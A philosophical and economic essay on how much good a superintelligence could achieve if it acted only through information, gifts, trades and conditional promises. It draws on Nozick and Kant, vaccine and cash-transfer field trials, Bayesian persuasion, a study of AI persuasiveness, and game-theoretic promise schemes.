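# How much good a superintelligence could do through consensual offers alone

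## What a consent-only agent may do, and what it is measured against

A consent-only agent affects people only through information, gifts, trades and promises that they may decline. The idea matters most for a superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A benevolent superintelligence might cure diseases, prevent famines and stop wars, with or without the agreement of the people concerned. How much of that good could it still do if it were allowed to act only with their agreement?

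Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from a society without government and argues that we should first work out everything people there could achieve by voluntary agreement. Only then can we see how serious the remaining problems are, and whether a state would be worse than those problems. We can assess a superintelligence in the same order, first working out what it could achieve through consensual offers and then examining the problems that remain.

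### Permitted and forbidden moves

The agent may tell people things, for example that a mole looks cancerous, that a bridge will not hold, or that a neighbour wants to sell. It may give things away and trade. It may make conditional promises, which are credible commitments to pay or act if it observes specified behaviour. It may also administer agreements that the parties have signed, for instance by holding their deposits and paying them out on the terms they chose.

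A consent-only agent may not use force, deceive, threaten, or take what belongs to someone else. Theories of coercion differ on where an offer turns into a threat. The agent also may not act on anyone without permission, and this rule forbids some acts that the others allow. An agent that put a harmless vaccine into a town's water supply without asking would break it, even though it hurt nobody and took nothing. Permission can also make a forbidden act allowed, as it does with surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of a boxing match. Everyone has a right not to be punched in the nose, and a boxer waives it by agreeing to the fight.

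Signed agreements let the agent do much more. Nozick observes that people in a dispute could choose their own judge, and that they presumably use the state's courts because only the state can impose a ruling on the loser. An agent that both sides trust, and that already holds a deposit from each, partly avoids this problem because nobody has to seize the loser's deposit. Nozick also notes that someone who wants supervision for his own good could appoint a board to supervise him. Similarly, a drinker could leave a sum with the agent and agree to forfeit it if he drinks.

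It is less clear how far such self-binding may go. Nozick would let an adult sign himself into slavery. That fits badly with the definition of a consent-only agent, since an offer must be something the person can refuse. Under a more cautious reading, the agent may keep the drinker's deposit but may not keep him locked in his room once he asks to leave.

### Beneficence and side constraints

The agent's aim is beneficence, promoting the good of others. Philosophers disagree about how much of it anyone owes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes the range of views. Peter Singer argued in his early work that the well-off should give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieves. Bernard Gert holds that morality forbids causing harm and that helping, outside special roles such as a doctor's, is only an ideal.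 On an influential view in between, rescue is a duty when someone's basic interests are in danger and the helper can probably avert the loss without significant risk or burden. A superintelligence would meet that last condition far more often than a human does, so the objection that beneficence demands too much is weaker in its case.

Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, distinguishes juridical duties, which external legislation can impose, from ethical duties, which it cannot, because no law can make a person adopt an intention. Beneficence is an ethical duty and an imperfect one, meaning that it leaves latitude about whom to help, how and how much. Baron and Fahmy point out in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that ethical duties give nobody a right to compel others to fulfil them. A landowner may well have a duty of kindness to let a flood wall cross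 his field, but on Kant's view no one may force him to fulfil it.

Kant's readers disagree about how much latitude the duty to help others allows. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends the latitudinal interpretation, on which a person may sometimes pass up a chance to help to pursue an interest of their own. On the rigorist interpretation of Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld, only another duty can excuse a failure to help. Galvin replies that Kant's best-known argument rules out only the policy of never helping anyone, and that many policies lie between this and helping at every opportunity. The dispute matters less for a consent-only agent, because when a person refuses its offer, the agent has a duty to hold back, and even a rigorist accepts that excuse. The two camps would disagree about an agent that could make a useful offer but doesn't. To find out how much good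 offers can do, we have to assume that the agent makes every useful one.

The rule against force is a side constraint, a limit on how the agent may treat people that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Nozick's formula is to choose, among the available acts that do not violate constraints C, the one that maximizes goal G. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which builds respect for rights into the goal and so requires violating a right whenever that leads to fewer violations overall. In his example, someone could calm a mob rampaging through a town by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. The goal of minimizing violations would require the punishment, but a side constraint would forbid it even if the mob continues its rampage.

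Nozick's reason is that persons are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain and later enjoys the benefit himself. When one person suffers so that another may gain, the sufferer gets nothing back, and no larger social being has both experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick explains that utilitarians can answer this without assuming a social being. They can hold that reducing total harm is always rational, and that a visit to the dentist is a case in which all the harm falls on one person.

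Nozick hopes to avoid the question of whether constraints may be broken to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter on his book, objects that his discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". If that is right, the argument from the separateness of persons supports constraints of some weight, but not absolute ones. The consent-only rule has no exceptions, so a person who accepts only the weaker conclusion would need another reason for the rule, such as distrust of a powerful agent's judgement about when to make an exception.

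### How the rule is stricter than ordinary constraints

Most versions of side constraints allow force in defence of others. Nozick follows John Locke in holding that people may defend themselves or others against those who invade their rights, and that bystanders may join a victim's defence if he calls on them. He would not prohibit force even against an innocent threat, such as a man whom someone else has thrown at you while you are at the bottom of a well. A consent-only agent may not use force in any of these cases. It can shout a warning, offer the attacker money or give the victim a shield, but if those fail it has to stand by. Many people will think this is reason enough to reject the rule.

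The agent also may not cross someone's boundary without permission and then pay full compensation, which Nozick allows in one part of his book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains this with a distinction from legal theory between property rules, under which others need the holder's permission, and liability rules, under which they may go ahead if they make good the loss. Nozick wavers between the two, and returns to property rules when he discusses ownership. A consent-only agent applies a property rule to every claim. The choice of rule also affects who gains. Nozick notes that a taker who pays just enough to leave the owner indifferent keeps the whole benefit of the exchange, whereas a seller in a market can usually bargain for some of it.

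The argument from separateness forbids sacrificing one person to benefit another. Nozick concedes that it would need further steps to also forbid forcing a benefit on someone for his own sake. The consent-only rule bars this kind of paternalism without those steps.

### What counts as consent

Valid consent usually has three conditions. The person must be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the choice. They must also have the relevant information and choose voluntarily, without force or manipulation by anyone else.

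The information condition matters especially for a superintelligence, because an agent that knows vastly more than its listener could steer him using only true statements. Nozick compares two sellers. One dislikes what the buyer will do with the goods but sells anyway because the price is good, and he has consented well enough. The other would have refused had he known the buyer's purpose, so the buyer is using him as a means, even if the buyer pays handsomely. Nozick leaves open whether the buyer must disclose that purpose. The safer rule for a consent-only agent is to disclose whatever it has good reason to think would change the other party's answer, although some bargains will fail as a result.

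Philosophers speak of consent in several senses, and only some of them amount to permission.

- Actual consent is a yes that the person has given, in words, in writing or by an unmistakable sign. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for the nurse has agreed about as clearly as one who signs a form.
- Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct such as staying in a country or failing to object. Nozick's verdict is that it "isn't worth the paper it's not written on".
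- Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under suitable conditions. John Rawls, Nozick's Harvard colleague, judges principles of justice by whether people would accept them in circumstances suited to agreement.
- Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot give it, as a parent does for an infant.

Hypothetical consent does not count as permission when a person is able to answer. A superintelligence might predict with great accuracy what each person would say, and if predictions counted as permission, it could act on millions of people without speaking to any of them, so the rule would constrain very little. The agent therefore has to ask, and a confident prediction of "yes" only means that asking is unlikely to prevent it from acting. Infants, people in comas and people not yet born cannot answer, so only a proxy could consent for them.

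### Baselines and bargains

Whether an offer makes someone better off depends on the baseline, which is the situation the offer is compared with. The obvious baseline is what would have happened had the agent stayed away, but it can be the wrong one when the agent already owes the person help. Suppose a lifeguard demands a thousand dollars before she will swim out to a drowning man. Her offer leaves him better off than if she stayed on the beach, but worse off than if she simply gave him the rescue she already owes him.

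A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A participation constraint is the requirement that each person expects to do at least as well by accepting an offer as by refusing it. A bargain can satisfy this constraint without being a Pareto improvement, because the constraint concerns only what the signatories expect. The bargain may still turn out badly for one of them, or hurt a neighbour who never agreed to it. A plan that would benefit everyone can also fail the constraint, because somebody expects to gain even more by refusing. He may be a holdout, someone whose agreement the others need and who delays to get a larger share.

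For simple sales, the participation constraint reduces to a reservation price, which is the least a seller would accept or the most a buyer would pay. An agent with large resources can meet high prices, but it cannot make a deal with someone who would refuse at any price.

### The yardstick and three projects

The natural measure compares three quantities: the good in the world if the agent does nothing (N), if it acts under the consent-only rule (C), and if the same agent, with the same knowledge and goodwill, acts without restriction (U). The share of achievable good that stays within reach is then

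(C − N) / (U − N).

The measure adds up benefits across different people, and Nozick would not accept such a total as a reason for doing anything to anyone. The measure can still show how much good a constraint rules out, which even someone who thinks the constraint is right should want to know.

Consider three projects. In the first, a patient wants a cure that the agent has found for her disease, and the cure is worth 40 units of good. In the second, a dam would protect a valley from floods, a benefit of 300, but would submerge the land of a hundred owners who each value their strip at 1, for a net good of 200. In the third, a jailer refuses every offer to release an innocent prisoner, whose freedom is worth 60. For simplicity, assume that the agent pays for the dam out of spare resources and could free the prisoner without injuring anyone.

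| What the agent may do | Cure | Dam | Prisoner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make offers only | 40 | 200 if all the owners sign, otherwise 0 | 0 | 240 or 40 |
| Make offers, and use force in defence of others | 40 | 200 if all the owners sign, otherwise 0 | 60 | 300 or 100 |
| Anything | 40 | 200 | 60 | 300 |

The consent-only agent achieves 80 percent of the possible good if all hundred owners sign and 13 percent if any of them does not, because most of this good depends on the dam. If each owner is 99 percent likely to sign and they decide independently, the chance that all of them sign is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and the expected share of the possible good is about 38 percent. If each owner is 99.9 percent likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign rises to about 90 percent and the expected share to about 74 percent. Skill at finding terms that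 suit each owner therefore matters a great deal to the consent-only agent, whereas an agent free to take the land and compensate the owners would not need it.

No such skill helps the prisoner. His 60 units, a fifth of the total, are lost because the rule is stricter than ordinary side constraints, which would have allowed an agent to break the lock.

Suppose the patient changes her mind and declines the cure. Of the agents in the table, only the unrestricted one now gets the 40 units, by treating her against her will. Whether the others have lost anything depends on whether she or the agent is the better judge of her good, and the table is based on the assumption that the agent's figure is correct.

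## Gifts, trades and advice offered to one person

A cure is among the easiest goods for a consent-only agent to deliver, because only the patient has to agree. If she refuses, she bears most of the loss, unless her disease is infectious. Schooling, money and a second opinion on a contract work the same way. A consent-only agent should come closest to matching an unrestricted agent when it offers goods like these. How close it gets depends on what it can offer and how many people accept.

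### What powerful AI might offer

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimates how much good powerful AI could do if everything goes right. Losey, in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, lists the main hopes as a century's worth of medical advances within ten years, cures for conditions such as depression, and less poverty. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and his company sells AI. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes the earlier one as a "dream" of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

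Amodei's estimate allows for human limits. He thinks an aligned AI, one whose aims fit with human values, would not want to break laws, harm people or throw society into disorder, so it would have to accept the legal rules on clinical trials, people's unwillingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. On the yardstick from the previous section, his estimate is nearer to C (offers only) than to U (no restrictions). The match with C is loose, because trial rules can stop a treatment that both the patient and the agent want.

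Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits over time. A consent-only agent could often get around them by changing its offer. If parents will not bring a child to a clinic five times, the agent could try to design a vaccine that needs one visit.

The opt-out problem, as Amodei calls it, is harder to design around. He fears a cycle in which the people "least able to make good decisions" turn down the technologies that would help them decide better, so that they fall further behind and perhaps become a "dystopian underclass". An unrestricted agent could break the cycle by force or stealth, but a consent-only agent can only improve the offer or explain it better.

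### Gifts and trades

An agent that can make almost anything for itself still has a reason to trade if it is benevolent. It will pay for things it has no use for because other people need them, and only people can supply some of those things. For example, it needs volunteers to test a new drug, and it needs the last speakers of a dying language in order to record it. It can also buy one farmer's surplus grain and give it to a village whose harvest failed.

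Whether the superintelligence should give something away or sell it depends on which people a price would turn away. Suppose a water pump costs it 10 to supply. The pump is worth 90 to one farmer, 40 to a second, and 5 to a third who lives beside a stream.

- At a price of 60, only the first farmer buys, and he gains 30.
- At a price of 10, the first two buy, and they gain 80 and 30.
- As a gift, all three farmers take a pump and gain 90, 40 and 5. The third pump is a waste, since it cost more than it is worth to him.

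A gift does more good than a trade when the price would drive away people who value the thing at more than its cost. The difference is much larger when those people are poor, because a farmer who badly needs a pump may have nothing to pay with. Charging does more good when supplies are short and the agent can't tell who will use them. A rich agent that knows its recipients well will seldom face that situation, so it should mostly give.

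Some people would rather pay, however, because payment leaves them owing nothing. The agent can also pay people to accept something that is good for them. A field trial in India shows how much difference such payments can make.

### Small rewards in Udaipur

*Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) reports a study in a poor part of Udaipur district in Rajasthan, where fewer than 2 percent of children aged one to three had received the full set of childhood vaccines. The vaccines were free, but a full course took at least five clinic visits, and 45 percent of the nurses in charge of immunisation were absent on a given workday.

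The researchers divided 134 villages at random into three groups. In 30 villages a local charity, Seva Mandir, ran an immunisation camp on a fixed day every month, and a social worker told mothers about it. In another 30 the charity ran the same camps and also gave parents a kilogram of lentils, worth about three quarters of a day's wage, for each vaccination, and a set of metal plates when the child completed the course. The remaining 74 villages had no camps. About 18 months later, 6 percent of young children in the villages without camps had the full set of vaccines, compared with 18 percent in the villages with camps alone and 39 percent in those with camps and rewards.

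If an agent free to use compulsion would have immunised every child, camps alone achieved (18 − 6) / (100 − 6), or 13 percent, of the possible gain, and camps with rewards achieved 35 percent. So even a free, safe and reliable service with a reward attached missed most of the possible gain, and the immunisation rate remained too low for herd immunity to protect the unvaccinated children.

Few of the parents seem to have objected to vaccines. In the villages with camps alone, 78 percent of children had at least one injection, about the same as the 74 percent in the villages with rewards. Without lentils, parents typically came two or three times and then stopped. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the parents had no strong fears but kept putting off a slightly inconvenient errand, and that the lentils turned the visit from a small loss into a small gain. That seems right for the families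 who came and then stopped, but it does little to explain why a quarter or so never came, with or without lentils on offer. Some of them may well have objected.

The rewards also halved the cost of fully immunising a child, from about $56 to $28. The charity paid its staff for the whole session however many people came, and the camps with rewards gave 13.4 injections a day, compared with 4.5 at the camps without them. Larger rewards might not have achieved much more. The biggest improvement came at the third and fourth injections, well before parents received the plates, which suggests that parents responded to getting a reward rather than to its size. Very large rewards might also lead people to accept what they would otherwise have good reason to refuse.

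The trial could not show what rewards would do without a reliable clinic, because no village was offered rewards alone. Villagers also already trusted Seva Mandir because it had worked in the area for more than 50 years, a history that a new superintelligence would lack.

### Refused cash in Homa Bay

GiveDirectly, an American charity that gives poor households cash without conditions, was unfamiliar to people in Homa Bay County in western Kenya when it arrived there in 2015. Its standard grant was about $1,000. *GiveDirectly* (2017), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts this at 121 percent of a year's consumption for each member of an average recipient family in Kenya. There was also good reason to expect the money to help, since a randomised evaluation in Kenya, described in J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households*, found that the charity's cash improved both economic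 and psychological well-being.

GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016) reports that about 45 percent of households in and around Homa Bay declined the charity's offer of roughly a year's salary with nothing asked in return. In Siaya, the Kenyan county where the charity had worked since 2011, over 95 percent of the people it approached had accepted. Staff found that people around Homa Bay could not believe a new organisation would give away so much money, and many explained it with rumours of cults and devil worship.

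*The gift of free money* (2022), by Mario Schmidt, an anthropologist who had been visiting the area for ten years, draws on fifteen long interviews with people who took the cash, people who refused it, people who did not qualify and former field staff. Many villagers believed the gift was the first half of a trade whose terms the donors were keeping secret, and feared that the donors would later demand the blood of their children. Some threw away their phones to cut the connection. One local politician spread such rumours at funerals, and a former GiveDirectly officer told Schmidt that the politician did so after failing to become the charity's public face in the area.

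Schmidt blames the form of the gift more than the villagers' ignorance. The giver was anonymous and asked for nothing, so people had to guess at a motive. The lentils in Udaipur were easier to understand, since they came from a charity the parents knew and the parents could see what the reward was for.

Some people refused on principle rather than because of rumours. One householder told Schmidt that his father and his church had taught him never to take anything for free. Schmidt and his assistant then offered him about $5 for his time, insisting that it was not a payment. He laughed, said that as the host he should have been giving them something, and asked them to leave. Another villager, Mary Akoth, told the American public broadcaster PBS that nobody can be comfortable taking money they have not worked for.

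So people declined good offers because accepting was a nuisance, they distrusted the giver, or they disagreed with the giver about what was good for them. A capable agent could remove much of the nuisance, for example by bringing the vaccine to the door on whatever day suits the family.

Distrust takes longer to overcome, and telling people the truth only sometimes helps. To reduce refusals, GiveDirectly went on the radio, recruited local opinion leaders and shared testimony from past recipients. In parts of one subcounty refusals fell from 80 to 20 percent within two months, while in another they stayed near 40 percent for weeks. A superintelligence might find it harder than a charity does to earn trust. People can visit a charity's office and question its staff, but they would have little means of checking the motives of an agent that understands far more than they do.

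When someone understands an offer and still disagrees that it would be good for him, the agent may have nothing to fix. The householder knew what the charity was offering and did not want money on those terms. If he is right about what makes his life go well, refusing did not make him worse off. The agent could still offer him a trade, such as work at a good wage, which might suit him better than a gift.

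High acceptance doesn't prove good consent either. Schmidt reports that a rumour spread in Siaya that Barack Obama, whose father came from the county, had arranged the money for the Luo, the community most people there belong to. Field officers told him that such stories helped people accept the programme. A consent-only agent would have to correct a rumour like that, and might lose some recipients by doing so.

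The Udaipur and Homa Bay cases show that refusal can be common among very poor people, who had the most to gain. They don't confirm Amodei's fear that the worst decision-makers are the most likely to opt out, because nobody measured how well the refusers made decisions.

### How true statements can steer a listener

An agent that wants to reduce mistaken refusals has to talk to people. Kamenica (2019), a review of research on persuasion, lists three ways to influence what someone does: change their incentives, make the action easier, or change their beliefs by giving them information. Gifts and trades work in the first two ways and advice in the third. Advice is easy to give and people are free to ignore it, but even true advice can greatly influence what they do.

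*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He can choose how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

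With no investigation she acquits everyone, since any given defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation. He designs it so that the report points to guilt for every guilty defendant and, with probability 3/7, for an innocent one. The results for 1,000 defendants are as follows.

| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
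|---|---|---|
| 300 guilty | 300 | 0 |
| 700 innocent | 300 | 400 |
| What the judge does | Convicts all 600 | Acquits all 400 |

Of the 600 people with a bad report, exactly half are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows 70 percent are innocent. The prosecutor has told no lies and hidden no results, and the judge has reasoned correctly.

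The trick works because a rational listener's beliefs must average out to the belief she started with. Here 60 percent of reports raise the probability of guilt to 50 percent and 40 percent lower it to zero, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Within that limit, the prosecutor can arrange the judge's beliefs as he likes. He makes her just certain enough to convict, and he loses no convictions from the reports that point to innocence, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

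The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. Without it, she decides 700 of the 1,000 cases correctly by acquitting everyone. With it, she convicts 300 guilty people and acquits 400 innocent ones, which is again 700 correct decisions.

She could protect herself by demanding stronger evidence. The largest share of defendants the prosecutor can get convicted is the starting probability of guilt divided by the probability she requires, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent in the example. If she required 90 percent, he could get only 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33 percent. Under his best investigation, she would then convict only 33 innocent people and decide 967 cases correctly. But she would have to acquit even when a report made guilt 80 percent likely, although convicting would be more likely to be correct in that case.

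A kind adviser can use the prosecutor's method. Suppose that 30 percent of patients with a certain symptom have a dangerous disease, and that each patient will agree to surgery only if she is at least 50 percent likely to have it. An agent that thinks they should all have surgery could choose a test that detects every case but also gives 3/7 of the healthy patients a positive result. Sixty percent of the patients would then test positive, each with a 50 percent chance of having the disease, and they would all agree to surgery on the basis of true information.

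An agent that wanted exactly what the patient wants would have no reason to withhold information from her, because better information never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average. The agent may be tempted to withhold information when it has its own view of what is good for her. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that aligning an adviser's preferences more closely with those of the person advised can lead the adviser to reveal less.

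A second adviser does not always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, each adviser may reveal less because the other is there, and the listener can end up worse off than with one adviser.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Economists use "persuasion" broadly. Little (2023) applies it to any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour in a direction the speaker prefers. A consent-only agent needs to distinguish among these attempts, since some would invalidate the consent they produce.

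An adviser informs a person by giving her the information she needs to decide well by her own standards, whatever she decides. He persuades her by arguing for a particular decision with reasons she can examine. He manipulates her by exploiting a mistake or weakness to get the decision, such as panic, a liking for flattery, or a false belief that he could easily correct. In Kenya, a field officer who explained the terms of the grant was informing people. A past recipient who urged his neighbours to accept and showed them his new roof would have been persuading them. An officer who knew that a villager was accepting because of the Obama rumour, and kept quiet, would have been manipulating her.

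One common criterion is whether the influence would survive if the person learned how it worked. The Obama rumour fails this criterion. The prosecutor passes, because the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing and convicts anyway. The criterion is therefore too weak for an agent that controls which evidence exists. Such an agent should also have to tell the patient that a sharper test is available and let her choose between the two. Disclosing what the agent already knows would not be enough, because the designer of a blurred test can honestly say that he does not know which positive results are false.

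### The Whispering Earring

Advice can also go wrong when it is sincere, accurate and complete enough for each decision. In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) describes a magic earring that whispers to its wearer. It first whispers "Better for you if you take me off", and never repeats this if ignored. From then on, its advice on the wearer's decisions is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. The wearers grow rich and much loved. They also come to rely on the earring for smaller and smaller choices, and after their deaths the higher parts of their brains are found to have wasted away.

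No single whisper counts as manipulation under the definitions above, because each one is true, serves the wearer's own goals, and leaves her free to ignore it. The harm is cumulative, because each time she follows the advice she gets less practice at judging for herself, until she can no longer refuse in any meaningful sense. An agent could get a person's valid consent to each piece of advice and still destroy that person's ability to consent.

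The opening warning does not solve this, because it gives no reason and comes before the wearer has any evidence that the earring is always right. By the time she has that evidence, the earring no longer mentions the subject. A consent-only agent should repeat its warning once the person has learned to trust it, and explain what she stands to lose.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* disputes the story's usual moral, that we should not hand our decisions to a benevolent adviser, however good the results. One possible defence of the earring is that the wearer's mind has in effect moved into it, much as some people hope to live on as computer copies of themselves. A commenter in the online discussion of *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* replies that the earring pursues the wearer's goals but makes better decisions than the wearer would have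 made, and that something that achieves your goals better than you do is not you. Another commenter, discussing *Sadly the whispering earring*, would happily accept an upload, and suspects that the earring gives its first warning only because it has absorbed the views of a culture that would count the change as a death.

The reply seems convincing about identity, but a wearer might not care about identity and might prefer a successful life with little thinking in it. If she chose that life knowing what she would lose, a consent-only agent could keep advising her, but it would not have to. It could decline to choose her breakfast, or explain its reasons so that she learns to reach the answer herself. She would then make some worse decisions in the short run. The agent therefore faces two opposite problems, since it fails to help some people who opt out of its advice and may damage others who,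 like the earring's wearer, always follow it.

### How persuasive AI already is

Experiments with current systems give some idea of how persuasive an artificial adviser could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

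The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then used a tool for two four-hour sessions that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, and they still moved opinion about 4 points less than the AI did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

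The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

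This makes it hard to judge consent by how a conversation looks. The AI persuaded people by making factual claims, as it would if it were informing them, and false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. If an agent talks someone out of a refusal in this way, her yes is weak evidence that the offer was good. The agent and whoever oversees it are then almost entirely responsible for accuracy. The agent could also write shorter messages at a slower pace, which would give her more time to object, and accept that it will change fewer minds.

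The findings may not carry over to offers about a person's own life. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about national policy or small donations, and people may resist more when a decision concerns their own body or savings. The AI's effect on the policy participants also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed them again a median of ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

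An agent that only wanted agreement would therefore ask for it at the end of the conversation, while one that wanted the person's settled view would let some time pass and ask again, at least before doing anything irreversible. Waiting does little harm if the offer is a course of study or a cash grant, but a patient whose disease is advancing may not have the time.

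## Conditional promises that help a group cooperate

A cure works for the patient who takes it whatever her neighbours decide, but many other goods need several people to act, and each person's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. A farmer may be glad to help build a flood dike but stay at home because he doubts that the others will come. A consent-only agent can make conditional promises to such a group. The resources these promises require depend on why the group is failing to cooperate.

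### Coordination failure and free riding

In a coordination failure, everyone would cooperate if they were sure the others would too. Suppose ten farmers can hold back a river with a dike that works only if all ten help build it. Helping costs each farmer 1, and the finished dike is worth 4 to each. A farmer who helps gains 3 if the other nine also help and loses 1 if any of them doesn't. A farmer who doesn't help gets 0.

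| What he does | All nine others help | At least one other stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 3 | −1 |
| Stays home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose ten farmers all want a dike. Each wants to help build it if he expects all the others to help, but would rather stay home if he doubts even one of them. The ten can therefore end up without a dike.

In a free-rider problem, each person gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Suppose the same ten farmers could clear a shared drainage channel. A day's work takes 1 unit of value from the farmer who does it and gives 0.4 units to each of the ten, including him.

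| What he does | All nine others work | None of the others works |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 3 | −0.6 |
| Stays home | 3.6 | 0 |

If all ten work, each gains 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3, as with the dike. But a farmer who stays home saves 1 and loses only 0.4, so he is 0.6 better off however many others work, and assuring him that they will work doesn't change this.

Real projects often involve both problems. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town where nobody would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows this about the others. The town still floods because even these people don't want to waste effort on a project that would fail.

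### Promises that the agent never has to pay

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) study an "interested party" in nearly the same position as a consent-only agent. It can only promise people payments that depend on what everyone does. It cannot change the rules of the situation, forbid any action or make anyone pay.

The only assumption about how people behave is that nobody chooses a dominated action. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well whatever other people do, and better in at least one case. The interested party succeeds if, given its promises, the only undominated actions left are ones it wants, and k is the most it might have to pay when people choose among those actions.

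In their example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone with the fast provider gets 6, and a user alone with the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of that provider's payoff. The first number in each cell is the first user's payoff.

| | Second user picks fast | Second user picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| First user picks fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
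| First user picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The users get the highest total payoff if they choose different providers, but each would like the other to take the slow one. The interested party promises the first user 10 if both pick fast, and the second user 10 if both pick slow. If the second user picks fast, the first now gets 13 from picking fast and 4 from picking slow. If the second picks slow, the first gets 6 from fast and 2 from slow, so he picks fast either way. If the first user picks fast, the second gets 4 from slow and 3 from fast. If the first picks slow, the second gets 12 from slow and 6 from fast, so he picks slow either way. Since they choose different providers, neither condition is met and the interested party pays nothing.

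The general result is a price formula. Let z be the outcome the agent wants, zᵢ person i's part in it, z₋ᵢ everyone else's part, and Uᵢ person i's payoff without any promises. The least the agent must be ready to pay is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

The term in brackets is what person i would gain by switching to the action xᵢ while everyone else does their part. The formula adds up each person's largest such gain. The agent cannot pay less, because anyone whose gain wasn't fully compensated would switch. It need not pay more, because its other promises apply only when somebody fails to do their part, which doesn't happen.

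A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can gain by switching alone. All the temptations are then zero, so an agent can secure an outcome at zero cost exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. All ten farmers helping with the dike is one such outcome. The agent can promise that if any farmer stays home, each farmer who helps will get 1.1. A farmer who helps then gets 3 if everyone else helps and 0.1 otherwise, compared with 0 for staying home, so all ten help and the agent pays nothing. If one farmer stayed home by mistake, the agent would owe the other nine a total of 9.9.

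The formula gives the cost of bringing about a single outcome. An agent that would accept any of several outcomes might look for the cheapest promises that lead to one of them. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, prove that this search is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A superintelligence could avoid the search by calculating the costs of a few good outcomes separately, but it might miss a cheaper plan.

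### Sharing the gains with a coin toss

A drawback of the promises to the two users is that the agent decides which of them gets 6 and which gets 4. Without the agent, the users could treat each other equally by each choosing a provider at random. Both must pick the fast provider 80 percent of the time for neither to gain by changing his odds. They then choose the same provider 68 percent of the time, and each gets only 3.6 on average.

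It works better for the agent to toss a coin in private and use the result to tell one user to take the fast provider and the other the slow one. Each user can then expect 5. This is a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a set of recommendations at random and gives each person only their own. Each person does best by following it as long as the others follow theirs.

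Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an agent can also bring about any correlated equilibrium at zero cost. The agent promises a large payment to anyone who follows their recommendation when someone else doesn't. People can still ignore its recommendations, so the agent uses only information and promises.

### What it costs to stop free riding

With the drainage channel, all ten farmers working is not an equilibrium, because each would gain 0.6 by staying home. The agent therefore promises 0.6 to every farmer who works, and slightly more if somebody else stays home, so that working is never worse than staying home and is sometimes better. All ten farmers work, for a total gain of 30, and the agent pays 10 × 0.6 = 6. That 6 is not lost, since it goes to the farmers.

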